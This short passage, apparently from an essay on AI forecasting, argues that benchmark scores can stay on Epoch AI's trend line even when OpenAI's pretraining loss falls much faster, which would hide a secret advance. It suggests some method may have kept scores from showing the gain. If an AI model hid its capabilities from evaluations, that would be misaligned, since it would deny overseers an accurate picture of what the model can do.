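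Benchmark scores can also stay on trend despite a secret advance. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast in February 2026, yet the record scores it set in February, March and April were all within 1.6 points of Epoch AI's trend line. OpenAI may have found a much better pretraining method that did little for benchmark scores, or one that kept it from falling below the trend.
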